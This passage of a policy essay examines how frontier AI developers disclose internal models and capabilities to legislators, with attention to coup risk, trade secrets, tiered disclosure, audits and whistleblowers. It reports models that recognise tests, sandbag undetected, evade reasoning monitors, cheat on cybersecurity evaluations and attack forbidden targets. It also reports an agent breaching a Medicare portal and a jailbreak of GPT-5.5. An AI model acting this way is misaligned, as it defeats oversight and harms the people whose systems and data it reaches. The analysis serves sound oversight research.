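Neither company lists a seizure of power among the risks its plan should address. OpenAI lists hacking, weapons of mass destruction, loss of control and self-improving AI, and Anthropic's list is very similar. OpenAI also argues that no single company should decide how fast AI develops, and Amodei's essay treats the balance of power between governments and citizens as a separate policy area, according to Open Magazine's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei Calls for Tougher AI Regulations Beyond Transparency*. So both companies acknowledge that power matters, but they justify disclosure by the danger of accidents and misuse. This helps explain why neither plan calls for disclosing who inside a company can use its strongest model.

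In August the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation published a third plan, *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*. Developers would report to a federal regulator on how far they had automated AI research, both every quarter and within four business days of a material change. The regulator would publish only a yearly aggregate. States could still set stricter rules, and an emergency order against a developer would lapse after 72 hours unless the government went to court. A judge would then see evidence of a present or imminent danger in time to act on it. Neither company's plan appears to provide for this.

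As of early December 2026, Congress had passed no federal disclosure law. On June 4, Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan released a 269-page discussion draft, the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act. It would require published frameworks, two independent audits a year and incident reports to federal regulators, with penalties of up to $1 million per violation per day, according to Tech Policy Press' *June 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (2026). It would also override state laws on AI model development for three years. *AI Policy Newsletter* (2026) reported in late June that the draft had no backing from the leaders of either chamber. Any bill that hasn't passed when the new Congress meets in January 2027 will have to be reintroduced.

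### What system cards reveal about internal models

No American law requires a company to report publicly on a model it keeps in-house, so the public depends on what developers choose to disclose. Three disclosures from 2026 show how much the information varies.

Anthropic's account of Claude Mythos Preview was the fullest. The company published the test results and the date when internal use began, and disclosed that staff had used the model widely during the later stages of its development. It also put their average productivity gain at a factor of four, as Charnock and colleagues note. A legislator could learn from this that the model was already speeding up the company's own work, but the average would not show whether a few people had gained far more than the rest.

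OpenAI was much briefer about Codex. It disclosed that its researchers had relied on Codex to monitor and fix the training of new versions. This is useful evidence that AI was helping to build AI, but it doesn't show how long Codex worked without supervision or whether anyone checked every change.

The public knows about Model 2 only from a risk report that Anthropic published under its own policy, which the company can change.

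From these documents, outsiders can learn a fair amount about what internal models do but little about who controls them. The state laws don't require a company to publish how many people can use an internal model or how senior they are. A company could restrict its best model to five executives and still comply with SB 53's publication rules.

### How complete the documents are, and who reads them

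The best-known measure of completeness is the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which researchers at Stanford and other universities have published since 2023. They score companies on 100 kinds of information, such as training data, computing power, risks and effects on users. The average was 37 in 2023, rose to 58 in 2024 and fell to about 40 in the December 2025 edition. Part of the fall may be due to that edition's tougher questions and different set of companies. Even so, most companies were leaving out a great deal shortly before SB 53 took effect.

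The index is less useful for judging what the public knows about internal models, because it scores companies on their flagship products. A company could also score highly while omitting the one piece of information that matters most for a power grab. A shorter index covering internal capabilities, access and uses would be better for this purpose.

There is less evidence about readers. In 2024, Weixin Liang and colleagues examined about 32,000 model cards, a shorter kind of document, on the site Hugging Face. Developers left the sections on limitations, evaluation and environmental impact blank most often. When the researchers added detailed cards to 42 popular models, downloads rose moderately, which suggests that some users notice documentation. But software developers choosing a free model have a practical reason to read about it that legislators may not have.

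A report can inform the public even if few people read it, as long as the right people do. METR, for example, pointed out how heavily Anthropic's assessment of Opus 4.6 relied on a staff survey. A journalist or a committee aide could then use METR's published criticism without reading the assessment itself. Anthropic had no legal duty to respond to the criticism.

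## Security and commercial secrecy

Anthropic published its reasoning about Opus 4.6, which allowed METR to criticise its reliance on a staff survey. But developers leave a good deal out of their public documents, sometimes with good reason. Publication could help attackers, show rivals which research works, give away trade secrets or expose government operations. These four reasons for secrecy apply to different kinds of information, and seldom to the facts that a legislature most needs.

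### What each reason covers

Attackers benefit most from instructions, such as the location of an unrepaired software flaw or a prompt that gets a model past its safeguards. They learn much less from a score for a model they can't use, though it may encourage them to attempt the same thing with a model they can use.

Rivals can learn from a result even when the developer keeps the method secret. In September 2024 OpenAI announced o1, its first model trained to reason at length before answering. The company published charts showing that o1 did better with more reinforcement learning and more time to think. Other companies then knew that this approach worked, and four months later the Chinese company DeepSeek released a comparable model. DeepSeek may already have been working on it, so it is unclear how much the charts helped.

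The most commercially valuable secrets concern how a company builds its models. Helen Toner, who leads a technology policy centre at Georgetown University and used to sit on OpenAI's board, listed them in April 2026 in her *Testimony before the U.S. Senate Committee on the Judiciary* (Toner, 2026): the model's weights, the methods for designing and training it, the training data, and the hardware. A training method may be short enough for an employee to remember and take to a new job.

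Toner then listed what outsiders most need from developers: test results, the goals a model is trained to pursue, the company's reasons for thinking its precautions are sufficient, data on internal use, and employees' warnings. The two lists hardly overlap, so she concluded that companies must not use intellectual property as an excuse for secrecy. She is clearly right about test scores and model specs. Data on internal use is a harder case, because a rival could learn a company's priorities from how it divides its computing power. Charnock and colleagues suggest giving this data only to regulators or auditors.

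Information about government operations includes which agencies use a model, what they use it for, and how it performs on the classified US benchmarks. Publishing this information could warn a foreign army. But protecting government operations is also the easiest reason for secrecy to abuse, because the executive decides what to classify. A president who used AI against his opponents could call that a government operation.

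| Information | Value to attackers | Value to rivals | Likely to reveal a valuable trade secret | Likely to expose government operations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score on a public benchmark | Low | Low | No | No |
| Training method | Indirect | High | Yes | No |
| Model weights | High | High | Yes | Only for a government model |
| Details of an unrepaired flaw | High | Low | No | If the government uses the software |
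| Number and seniority of people with access | Low | Low | No | If officials are among them |

### Coup risk and misuse risk

Forethought compares the danger that someone uses a powerful capability for a coup with the danger that it spreads to terrorists or foreign enemies. The risk of a coup is very high when only one person or group has access, and it falls as more independent people gain access. The danger of spread rises as more people gain access, because any of them could be careless or malicious.

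An example with invented numbers shows why a middle course is attractive. If each person with access independently had a 30% chance of noticing and stopping someone else's coup plot, a plotter would get past one person 70% of the time, but past ten only about 3% of the time (0.7^10). If each person also had a 0.1% chance per year of leaking or misusing the capability, the yearly chance that at least one would do so would be about 1% for ten people and 63% for a thousand. The first ten people would therefore provide most of the protection against a coup, while most of the misuse risk would come from people added after them.

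The calculation assumes that the ten people are independent of one another. Ten aides to the same president might all stay silent, which would leave the risk of a coup almost as high as if he had sole access. Forethought therefore wants the group to include auditors and members of both the executive and the legislature.

The right number of people also depends on the capability. Forethought would restrict military capabilities and require government supervision of any private company's research into weapons that could enable a coup. Research inside the government would need oversight from both the executive and the legislature.

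If the capability is hacking, the first systems to secure would be those of the developers, the armed forces, and the organisations that oversee developers. Defenders and attackers both start by looking for flaws, so several people would review the logs of early use, and the developer would have to show that the model couldn't hack the monitoring system.

AI research capabilities need a different rule because employees must use them every day. Forethought doesn't want a small group of executives to have much better research AI than everyone else, whether through better models or more computing power. Projects that use a lot of computing power would need approval from more people.

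Where strategic advice is too dangerous to make public, Forethought recommends giving trusted outsiders the same access as the head of state and the company's executives, or at least letting them monitor how those people use it. For a legislature, this is the most important recommendation and the hardest to enforce. A president is unlikely to let the opposition read his conversations about strategy, so giving the opposition an equally good adviser is more realistic than monitoring.

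All this advice concerns access. Far more people can safely have information about a capability.

### A finding disclosed in stages

Tiered disclosure gives full information to a few trusted recipients and redacted versions to wider groups. The redacted versions can include more detail as the danger passes. Software security already works this way. For example, Anthropic's *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities* sets deadlines for flaws that the company reports from January 2027.

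Suppose a developer's internal model finds 30 serious flaws in a program that hospitals and government offices use to transfer files. A human researcher confirms them on day 0, and the program's makers release a fix on day 14.

| Day | Software makers | Auditor | Legislative committee | Public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Full details of each flaw, with suggested repairs | The same details, the test logs, and access to the model | Notice that an internal model has found serious flaws in widely used software | A coded fingerprint of each finding |
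| 7 | Help with the repair | The complete list of people who can use the model; drafts of the committee's briefing and the public statement | Closed briefing on what the model can do unaided, which sectors are exposed, how many people can use the model, and whether officials are among them | A statement of the capability, with test scores but no product named |
| 14 | Approval to tell customers | Confirmation that the repair works | Name of the program and a list of exposed government systems | Name of the program, severity of the flaws, and advice to update |
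| 44 | Advance copy of the technical report | Final report to check against the original findings | Full report, and any change in who can use the model | Technical details of the flaws |

The dates for naming the program and publishing the details follow Anthropic's policy. Anthropic aims to share details publicly after 30 days for serious flaws, or as soon as a fix is available, and then usually waits another 30 days before publishing the full technical details. The policy doesn't cover the committee or the auditor, so the dates for them are only a suggestion.

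The fingerprint is a cryptographic hash, a string of characters calculated from a document. Nobody can practically reconstruct the document from it, but changing a single comma produces a different string. When the company publishes the details on day 44, anyone can check that it hasn't altered them since day 0.

The committee can wait to learn where the flaws are until the fixes are released. If a member talked to a reporter on day 8, the public would learn that a company had an impressive hacking model, but attackers would still not know which program to attack. The committee needs to know early who can use the model, because sole access would worry it even if software makers repaired every flaw. The auditor can work in the company's offices under a confidentiality agreement, as Toner recommends for sensitive material.

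If attackers were already using a flaw, Anthropic's policy would cut the 30-day period to seven days. If the makers were progressing but needed more time, they could get another 14 days. If they didn't reply within 15 days, Anthropic would take the matter to an outside coordinator. A law on capability disclosure could copy these rules so a developer couldn't delay a briefing indefinitely by saying repairs were still under way.

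### The restricted release of Claude Mythos

Anthropic did something similar when it announced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026. *Project Glasswing* (2026) publicly reported that the model had found thousands of serious flaws. It described three that the software's makers had already fixed, including a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. For many of the others, Anthropic published only hashes.

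Access to the model was much narrower. The launch partners included Amazon Web Services, Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, and more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software could also use it. Anthropic offered up to $100 million in credits for their defensive work with the model.

Anthropic's public ledger of flaws in open-source software shows how disclosure in stages works. Before notifying a program's maintainers of a flaw, Anthropic publishes only a hash and a date. It adds the flaw's severity after notifying them, and names the program and the type of flaw when the disclosure period ends. By November 2, Anthropic (2026) had reported 5,087 flaws found by Mythos Preview and other Claude models, and knew of repairs for 629.

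The restricted release gave defenders a head start. A May 22 update to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reported that Anthropic and its partners had found more than ten thousand serious flaws. Mozilla, for example, fixed 271 flaws in one version of Firefox, over ten times as many as it had found two versions earlier with an older Claude model. If Anthropic had released the model to everyone in April, attackers could have looked for the same flaws while defenders were still learning to use it.

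How much this protected people depends on how quickly the flaws were repaired. In May, some maintainers asked Anthropic to slow down because they couldn't keep up with its reports. By November, Anthropic knew of repairs for only about 12% of the open-source flaws it had reported, though it may have missed some. It later offered $35 million in credits to organisations that help maintainers, according to its *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders*. The time for repairs was also limited. In June, Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) predicted that many other companies would have comparable models within 6 to 12 months.

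The strongest complaint about the programme is that a private company decided who could defend themselves with the best tool. In June Anthropic added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries, mostly providers of critical infrastructure. It estimated that a major attack on most of them could affect over 100 million people. That is a sensible criterion, but Anthropic alone chose and applied it. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Offers Mythos Model Access to 150 Additional Groups* (2026) reported that the company also declined to name the new members. Outsiders therefore couldn't check whether it had favoured its customers or investors. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (2026) cited a Financial Times report that the new members included NATO and the EU's cybersecurity agency.

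Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) describes organisations lobbying Anthropic for two months to get access. OpenAI was vetting security researchers for a version of GPT-5.5 with fewer safeguards. A security firm that either company turned down could fall behind its competitors, and a government might have to stay on good terms with an American company to protect its networks.

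The programme's confidentiality rules made the concentration worse at first. Quartz (2026) reported that partners originally had to keep their findings inside the programme. The Next Web's *Project Glasswing partners can now share Mythos findings beyond the programme* reported that financial regulators were privately pressing for wider sharing. Anthropic loosened the rules in May, and Computing's *Anthropic softens restrictions on Mythos vulnerability reporting* lists government agencies, journalists and the public among those whom partners could now inform. It also reports that Josh Gottheimer, a Democratic congressman, wrote to Anthropic about the restrictions. According to Tech Brew, Anthropic told the Wall Street Journal that partners had asked for confidentiality. Their request was understandable, since a bank doesn't want everyone to know how many security flaws it has.

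The executive also had power over access. According to Masnick and Gellis in *mythos*, a collection of Techdirt blog posts, the executive imposed the June export controls on Mythos 5 and Fable 5 (the public version, with stronger safeguards) after Amazon told it about a way around the safeguards. Amazon was a launch partner and one of Anthropic's biggest investors.

The partner programme reduced the risk of a coup compared with keeping the model entirely internal, because dozens of organisations could use the capability to strengthen their own systems. But the partners couldn't see how Anthropic's own staff used the model, so they were poorly placed to notice a plot inside the company. Limiting access in April was justified, but choosing the partners without any outside check was harder to justify. Anthropic suggested that an independent body might eventually be better suited to run such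 projects. In the meantime, Anthropic could have published its criteria and let an outsider review refusals. In October it moved to three levels of access that security teams can apply for. An application process is fairer than lobbying, though Anthropic still decides who gets access.

### Whether disclosure speeds up rivals

Even a report that helps no attacker could make competitors work harder. In his AI Futures Project essay, Kokotajlo says he used to expect announcements of major advances to make rivals race faster, but now thinks they will race about as hard as they can regardless. He also expects the Chinese government to learn what is happening through spying and hacking, whether or not the American public knows. If he is right, publishing test results and safety cases would do little harm, because China would already know most of what they contain and the rest wouldn't help it build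 anything.

Toner's testimony gives some support to the point about spies. In 2023 a hacker got into OpenAI's internal discussions and took details of how it develops its technology. In January 2026 a jury convicted a former Google employee of stealing confidential information, much of it about AI chips. Toner argues that anyone weighing a disclosure should consider that the information is already at risk inside the company. But information at risk of theft may never be published, and these cases don't show that China learns everything in time to use it.

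Critics of Kokotajlo's essay reply that his proposals would greatly help competitors. Rivals could use high internal scores to decide which research to pursue and to persuade investors to fund it. If employees could talk freely about internal models, they might give away more. The critics are particularly concerned about other American companies. These companies probably spy on one another less effectively than the Soviet Union spied on the Manhattan Project, so disclosure could give them information they would never have stolen.

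Kokotajlo's defenders answer that people in the industry and their investors already know roughly what is going on, so the public would learn more from disclosure than competitors would. They add that a company that publishes alone may lose part of its lead, but under a rule that binds all companies it would also learn about its rivals. It is still unclear whether a closer race makes companies spend less on safety, since a company far ahead could use its lead either to be careful or to get further ahead.

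For coup risk, helping the second company catch up is partly a benefit, since a single company far in front is the most dangerous case. The critics' objection is much stronger against sharing access and methods than against sharing scores. Toner told the senators that Anthropic had found three Chinese companies using more than 24,000 accounts and 16 million exchanges to train their own models on Claude's answers. They could not have done this with only a published table of scores. Kokotajlo's plan to let ten thousand researchers use internal models would therefore need close monitoring, which he proposes. A legislature can get most of the information it needs without that risk.

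### Publishing almost all research

The AI Futures Project went much further in 2026 with Plan A, a proposed agreement between the United States and China to regulate frontier AI together. Its preferred version includes "total research transparency", under which companies would publish nearly all their algorithms, code, experiments and documentation almost immediately. They would withhold model weights, a significant part of the training data and a small amount of other sensitive information.

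To make this possible, companies would do all their AI research in data centres that both governments monitor. One internal database would hold the model weights and other secrets, and no human could read it directly. A second would hold everything else, and anyone could request material from it. Anything that left the data centre would also go into a public archive. Members of the public could buy computing time inside and run experiments on unfinished models.

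A limit of about one megabyte per second on outgoing data would make it harder to smuggle out a model's weights. Toner puts a leading model's weights at several terabytes, and five terabytes would take about 58 days to transfer at that rate. A patient thief who could disguise the weights as ordinary research data could still get them out, so the project treats the limit as one layer of protection among several.

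The project acknowledges that secrets would leak. It estimates, very roughly, that outsiders would learn about 67% of algorithmic progress under total transparency, 47% if researchers worked in closed sites that released redacted reports, and 14% if they couldn't leave the site at all. The leaked methods would help anyone running a covert AI project. The project accepts this risk because it fears badly informed regulation more than covert projects, and because it thinks companies would race less if any discovery were immediately available to their competitors.

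They add that a company might avoid studying its models' misbehaviour if it couldn't hide embarrassing results, and might prefer research that only looks good. They also think the leading companies and much of the US executive would probably oppose the plan, because the companies would be giving up some of their most valuable property and the United States much of its lead over China.

Publishing all this would be reckless without the agreement with China. With it, the plan has one large advantage over ordinary disclosure, because anyone could follow how a company trained a model and look for signs of a secret loyalty, which test scores would never show. But Congress can find out who controls a dangerous model without the public having every algorithm. Toner would keep training methods and full datasets confidential, which is the better approach for a country acting alone.

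### Trade-secret law and public records

American trade-secret law protects more than the methods and data on Toner's list. Under the Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016, information can qualify if it has economic value because others don't know it and its owner takes reasonable steps to keep it secret. An unreleased model's test score might meet this definition. But calling something a trade secret doesn't stop a legislature from requiring its disclosure.

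The Constitution may require the government to pay for secrets it reveals. In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), the Supreme Court considered health and safety data that a pesticide maker had given to a federal agency. The Court held that the government might owe the company compensation if the agency disclosed data it had promised to keep secret, but not if the company had submitted the data knowing that the agency could disclose it. A disclosure law should therefore state in advance what officials may publish. Advance notice may not always be enough, since in 2002 a federal appeals court blocked a Massachusetts law that would have let the state publish the ingredients of each cigarette brand. That ruling is a weak argument against publishing test scores, however, because a recipe is much closer to a training method than to a score.

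Federal law further protects information that a company gives to a federal agency. Under the Trade Secrets Act, an official who reveals it without legal authority must be fired and can be imprisoned for up to a year. An official alarmed by a developer's confidential report would have good reason to hesitate before telling anyone outside the agency.

A journalist could ask for the same report under the Freedom of Information Act, which gives the public a right to federal agencies' records. The law exempts trade secrets and confidential commercial information. In 2019 the Supreme Court made the exemption easier to use, ruling that companies don't have to show that disclosure would seriously harm their competitive position. Information counts as confidential if the company normally keeps it private, at least if the government has promised to do so too.

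A request for a developer's test results would go roughly like this:

1. The agency finds the report and tells the developer about the request.
2. The developer marks what it wants to keep secret and explains why.
3. The agency decides what to redact. If it rejects the developer's objections, it must warn the developer before releasing anything.
4. The journalist can sue for more of the report, or the developer can sue to prevent its release. A judge then decides, and may read the full report in private.

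The exemption covers information that the government obtained from somebody else. If government testers tested a model themselves, the score would be the government's own information, so officials would find it harder to withhold as a commercial secret unless it revealed something the company had supplied. They could still classify it or argue that it was part of an internal discussion. European law gives the public more access in one respect, because EU institutions must release commercial information they could otherwise withhold if there is an overriding public interest.

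Congress has a stronger claim to confidential information than journalists do. The Freedom of Information Act's exemptions do not authorize agencies to withhold information from Congress, and in 1976 a federal appeals court let the Federal Trade Commission give a House subcommittee an oil company's confidential gas reserve estimates. But the Justice Department applies this rule only to committees acting through their chairs, and treats a member who asks alone much like any other citizen. A minority-party member might therefore get the same redacted pages as a journalist.

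The 2016 Act also lets employees reveal a trade secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer to report a suspected violation of law. But a chief executive who keeps a powerful model for himself may not be breaking any law, so an employee who reported him could be taking a serious risk. Toner urged senators to pass the AI Whistleblower Protection Act, which would protect more of these warnings.

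In most of these arrangements, whoever first decides what to redact has an interest in the result. California's SB 53 lets developers redact their public documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. They must describe what kind of information they removed and why, as far as those concerns allow. The executive branch decides what to withhold from classified material, and judges rarely overrule it. It would help to have independent auditors check redactions, and to have a short list of facts that a company could never withhold from a legislative committee as trade secrets. The list should include how many people can use each internal model, how senior they are, and whether anyone can use it without safeguards.

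## Checking that disclosures are true and complete

A law could require a company to tell Congress how many people can use each of its internal models, but the company could still report the wrong number. The people who approve a disclosure often have the most to gain from a secret advantage, and few readers can test the model themselves. Congressional staff, for example, can't log in to a model that isn't on sale or count the copies running in a data centre.

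### How a disclosure can mislead

| How the disclosure misleads | Example | What could reveal it |
|---|---|---|
| It leaves out a model | The chief executive's private version is missing from the list | Computing logs that show work by an unlisted model |
| The test is too weak | Testers stop after a few attempts | An outsider's own, more persistent test |
| Nobody tests the strongest version | Testers get a version with safeguards and little computing power | A comparison of the tested model with the one staff use |
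| The result comes late | The company reports in March on a model that staff began using in October | Dated records of the tests and of first use |
| The model behaves differently when it detects a test | It holds back, or follows rules it would otherwise break | Its written reasoning, further training, and its record in ordinary work |

A company that hides a model has to leave it out of its disclosure knowingly, but the other failures can occur even when every sentence in the disclosure is accurate. California bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, but it exempts reasonable statements made in good faith, so a company that honestly reported the score from a weak test would probably not be breaking the law.

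Scores can also be too high. Britain's AISI found that every frontier model it tested tried to cheat on cybersecurity tests, according to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*. Some searched the internet for solutions, and others attacked the system hosting them. An inflated score wastes legislators' attention, but a score that is too low is more dangerous because nobody will investigate a capability the model seems to lack.

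### Models that recognise a test

A model shows evaluation awareness when it recognises that it is being tested. Testers usually detect this by reading its chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before answering.

Apollo Research tested whether OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra would falsify data labels in a simulated research task. Astra did so in 17 of 10,000 runs, compared with 36 of 100 for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. But Apollo warned in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) that such low rates were not substantial evidence about the model's behaviour. Apollo had only three days for its tests, and Astra's reasoning mentioned being in a test in 41.1% of samples at one high reasoning setting and 50.6% at the maximum.

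Awareness of being tested can also make a model look worse. In AISI's simulated hacking exercises, Astra attacked forbidden targets in 60 of 499 runs when its instructions did not mention internet access. It often considered that the targets might be fake. If it attacked only when it correctly judged them to be fake, it might leave real targets alone. AISI was still running experiments to test this.

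OpenAI's own tests have the same weakness. In one, Astra left alone a planted target that Sol had usually attacked. *OpenAI's Astra alignment claims are dubious*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that the set-up was contrived and that Astra reasoned about its grading in at least half of the runs. Six days after publishing the card, OpenAI added a warning that not observing failures does not prove the model is reliable in other settings.

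By November the problem had grown. Mowshowitz (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, quotes OpenAI's system card for the next version, which reported more signs of evaluation awareness than in GPT-6 Astra. In some tests, the new model was also better at evading monitors that read its reasoning. Mowshowitz expects future versions to be aware of evaluation all the time unless OpenAI changes course. The measured rates are probably already too low, since a model can recognise a test without writing that it has. The problem extends beyond OpenAI. Ivanov, in *Igor Ivanov's Shortform*, points out that Apollo gave evaluation awareness as a reason it could not properly assess Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6.

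Most of these tests measure whether a model behaves well. For capability information, the bigger worry is sandbagging, which means doing badly on purpose. OpenAI found that GPT-6 Astra, when told to sandbag, could do so without its monitors detecting it. Forethought had warned that a chief executive could order a model to sandbag. OpenAI's result shows that a tester might not catch this, but not that anyone has given such an order.

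Testers have two partial remedies. One is to train the model a little further on good answers. Ryan Greenblatt, Fabien Roger and colleagues showed in 2024 that this often restores abilities that researchers have trained a model to hide, though they used much weaker models. The other is to make tests resemble real work. When OpenAI had Astra redo 54,218 coding tasks from its own staff, the model's reasoning showed awareness of a test in 9.6% of them. That is far below Apollo's figures but well above the 0.76% rate in the original work, which several models had done.

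### The Medicare portal breach

An incident in Australia shows that an unwelcome fact can be slow to reach a government even when a company intends to share it. In June 2026, an internal OpenAI agent researching medical spending broke into a statistics portal for Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme, and retrieved non-public data. The agent lacked the usual safeguards of public models. OpenAI said it found no evidence that the agent had seen patients' records.

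Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the delay from emails and text messages that a minister tabled in parliament. The breach took place on June 19, Australian time. OpenAI's security team had recorded it by August 12, after a review of "billions of agent evaluation and training runs". The company emailed Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, on September 10, and the prime minister's office learned of the breach nine days later.

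OpenAI therefore had not noticed the breach for up to 54 of the 92 days. For at least 29 more it knew but had not told Australia, and for the other nine the warning was making its way through the government. *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) reports that the email had gone to an inbox for public tip-offs, which staff checked once a day. Earlier that month Sam Altman had met the acting prime minister, Richard Marles, who said Altman did not mention the breach. OpenAI said it had wanted to finish its investigation first, but accepted that it should have shared preliminary findings sooner. The prime minister, Anthony Albanese, thought the company had taken "way too long", according to Kobie's *Australian prime minister says it took ‘way too long’* (2026).

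This was an incident rather than a hidden capability, and there is no sign that OpenAI was trying to conceal a stronger model, but it is still useful evidence about delay. A deadline that runs from discovery, like California's 15 days for serious incidents, would not have shortened the longest part of the delay, because the company had not yet noticed the incident. A disclosure law should also name the official who must receive a report, so that it doesn't sit in a public inbox. Services Australia seems to have learned of the breach from OpenAI, even though it had its own server to examine. The delay could easily be longer for a secret capability, because a test inside a company leaves no trace anywhere else.

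### What an auditor would need

Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) describe four levels of assurance in *Frontier AI Auditing*, which differ in how much an auditor takes on trust. At the lowest level, which they consider the peak of current practice, auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them and can draw conclusions mainly about one system. Brundage and colleagues want the leading companies to reach the second level soon, where auditors get more access to private information and review the company as a whole. An auditor could rule out serious deception by the company only at the highest level, and neither of the top two levels is feasible yet. A legislature worried about a plot by a chief executive needs the highest level, so for now it should treat a clean audit as helpful but inconclusive.

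The paper would give auditors access to models' internals, training processes, computing records and governance records, and let them interview staff. To check a disclosure about internal models, an auditor could use that access as follows:

1. Compare the computing logs with the list of models. If the data centres ran for 100 million GPU-hours and the listed models account for 92 million, the company has to explain the other eight million. The auditor needs the entries for single jobs as well as the totals.
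2. Compare the digital fingerprint of the tested model with those of the models that staff use.
3. Run tests that the company did not choose, with the reasoning visible, the safeguards off and as much computing power as the heaviest internal user gets.
4. Interview staff in private, including the people who ran the company's tests, and ask what the disclosure omits.

Redactions need a separate check, in which the auditor compares the full and public versions. The auditor should confirm that each deletion fits the reason the company gives for it, and that someone who read only the public version would reach the same conclusion as someone who read everything. For example, a company might have good reason to remove the method of a hacking test, but also delete the sentence revealing that only three people can use the model. An auditor who objects should be free to say publicly that the redactions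 are misleading, without revealing what was removed.

Audits go out of date quickly, so Brundage and colleagues want each conclusion to lapse when its assumptions stop holding, for example after a major change to a model. They would send the full report to the company's board and executives and, in some cases, to regulators, and give everyone else a summary. This is sensible if the danger is a faulty model. But the full report should also go to a congressional committee, because the danger may be the chief executive, who would otherwise see all the evidence while Congress saw only the summary.

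### The access outsiders had in 2026

Apollo's access to GPT-6 Astra fell well short of this. It had three days with the model and could read its reasoning on only two of them. Apollo had never been able to read GPT-5.6 Sol's reasoning, so it had to compare Astra's awareness of being tested with that of an older model.

AISI tested the safeguards on OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and, after six hours of expert work, found a universal jailbreak, a technique for getting round them. OpenAI fixed the weakness and said its own outside testers had confirmed the fix. But Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026) reports that AISI could not properly test the final configuration, so the public had to rely on OpenAI's word that the fix worked.

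METR came closer to a real audit. Charnock and colleagues report that, for METR's review of how Anthropic's models might commit sabotage, Anthropic gave METR existing internal documents and answered its questions in writing and in conversation. Documents that staff wrote before they expected an outside reader are good evidence because nobody tailored them to the audit. However, Anthropic redacted much of the evidence in METR's later study of AI research at the company.

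The American government's testers could use models with few or no safeguards, which is better access than most private evaluators describe. But none of these evaluators is known to have received a complete list of a company's models or the full logs of who used them. They could therefore learn a lot about the models a company showed them but little about any others.

### Who pays and appoints the auditor

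Developers mostly choose their own evaluators. Brundage and colleagues note that the contracts are rarely public and that developers can strongly influence the timing, scope and publication of the evaluations. Many of these researchers work for organisations that evaluate AI, so they would gain from compulsory audits, but their complaint is consistent with what happened to Apollo and AISI.

The best evidence that how auditors are paid affects what they report comes from the Indian state of Gujarat, where factories used to choose and pay the auditors who measured their pollution. In an experiment published in 2013, Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan randomly assigned auditors to some factories, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund and had other people recheck some of their readings. These auditors were about 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory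 met the pollution standard, and the factories then polluted less. Judging an AI model is much harder than measuring smoke, but auditors chosen and paid by an AI developer would have the same incentive to please their client.

Frontier developers could likewise pay into a fund, and an independent body could assign the auditors. Random assignment would be difficult while only a few organisations can do the work. Evaluators that refuse a company's money still aren't independent if the company can deny them access next time, so a legal right of access would help more.

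Letting the executive appoint the auditor would deal with the companies' influence but leave a president unchecked. The executive already has a stake in who uses frontier models. In June 2026 OpenAI limited the first release of GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners at the government's request, and told the government who they were, according to OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 Preview System Card* (2026). An administration that helps restrict access should not be the only one checking who has it, and CAISSI's move towards the White House makes the problem worse.

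Brundage and colleagues suggest a non-profit body to supervise AI auditors, modelled on the board that oversees the auditors of American listed companies. The Securities and Exchange Commission appoints that board's members, and in 2025 its chair resigned at the request of the commission's new head. A similar body for AI might be tough on developers but still vulnerable to pressure from a president. The Government Accountability Office is a better model for checking the executive, because its head serves a single 15-year term and only Congress can remove him. But its auditors would need security clearances from the executive to see classified tests. Leaders of both parties would also have to agree on who fills any special AI auditor post, since otherwise the president's allies could choose someone docile.

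### Employees who report

If a developer leaves a model out of its disclosures and the auditor misses it, an employee may be the only person who can warn anyone. That employee needs a way to send evidence without the company tracing it, and protection from being sacked or sued. The law should also let the employee go directly to legislators, in case the executive branch is involved in the omission.

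Contracts can silence people who have done nothing wrong. Until May 2024 OpenAI asked departing staff to promise never to criticise the company, or risk losing equity they had already earned. Kokotajlo, who worked there before writing his essay on secret AI projects, refused to sign, although he expected to lose about 85% of his family's wealth. OpenAI dropped the demand after journalists exposed it.

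Federal law protects AI workers who disclose misconduct only in some cases. Employees of listed companies are protected when they report securities fraud to Congress, and employees of most federal contractors are protected when they tell a member of Congress about an abuse of authority connected with a contract. Neither rule clearly covers an employee who reports that the chief executive is using an internal model to plan his political career.

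The AI Whistleblower Protection Act, which Republican senator Chuck Grassley introduced with members of both parties in May 2025, would fill much of the gap in whistleblower protection. It would protect staff who tell a regulator, a manager or any member of Congress that a company has failed to deal with a substantial and specific danger to public safety or national security, even if the company broke no law. An employee who suffered retaliation could seek reinstatement and double back pay, and no contract could waive these rights. The bill does not appear to have become law.

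California's SB 53 gives special whistleblower protections only to employees whose job includes assessing or managing the risk of serious safety incidents. They can report a catastrophic danger or a breach of the law to the state attorney general, a federal authority or a manager with power to act, but the list doesn't include legislators. Other staff must rely on the state's general whistleblower law, which mainly covers illegal conduct. Large developers must also run an anonymous internal channel and share its reports every quarter with their directors and officers, except any officer accused in a report.

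New York's general law is better in one respect, because it protects employees who tell a member of Congress or a state legislature about a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety. But employees must usually try to warn their employer first, which could tip off a plotter.

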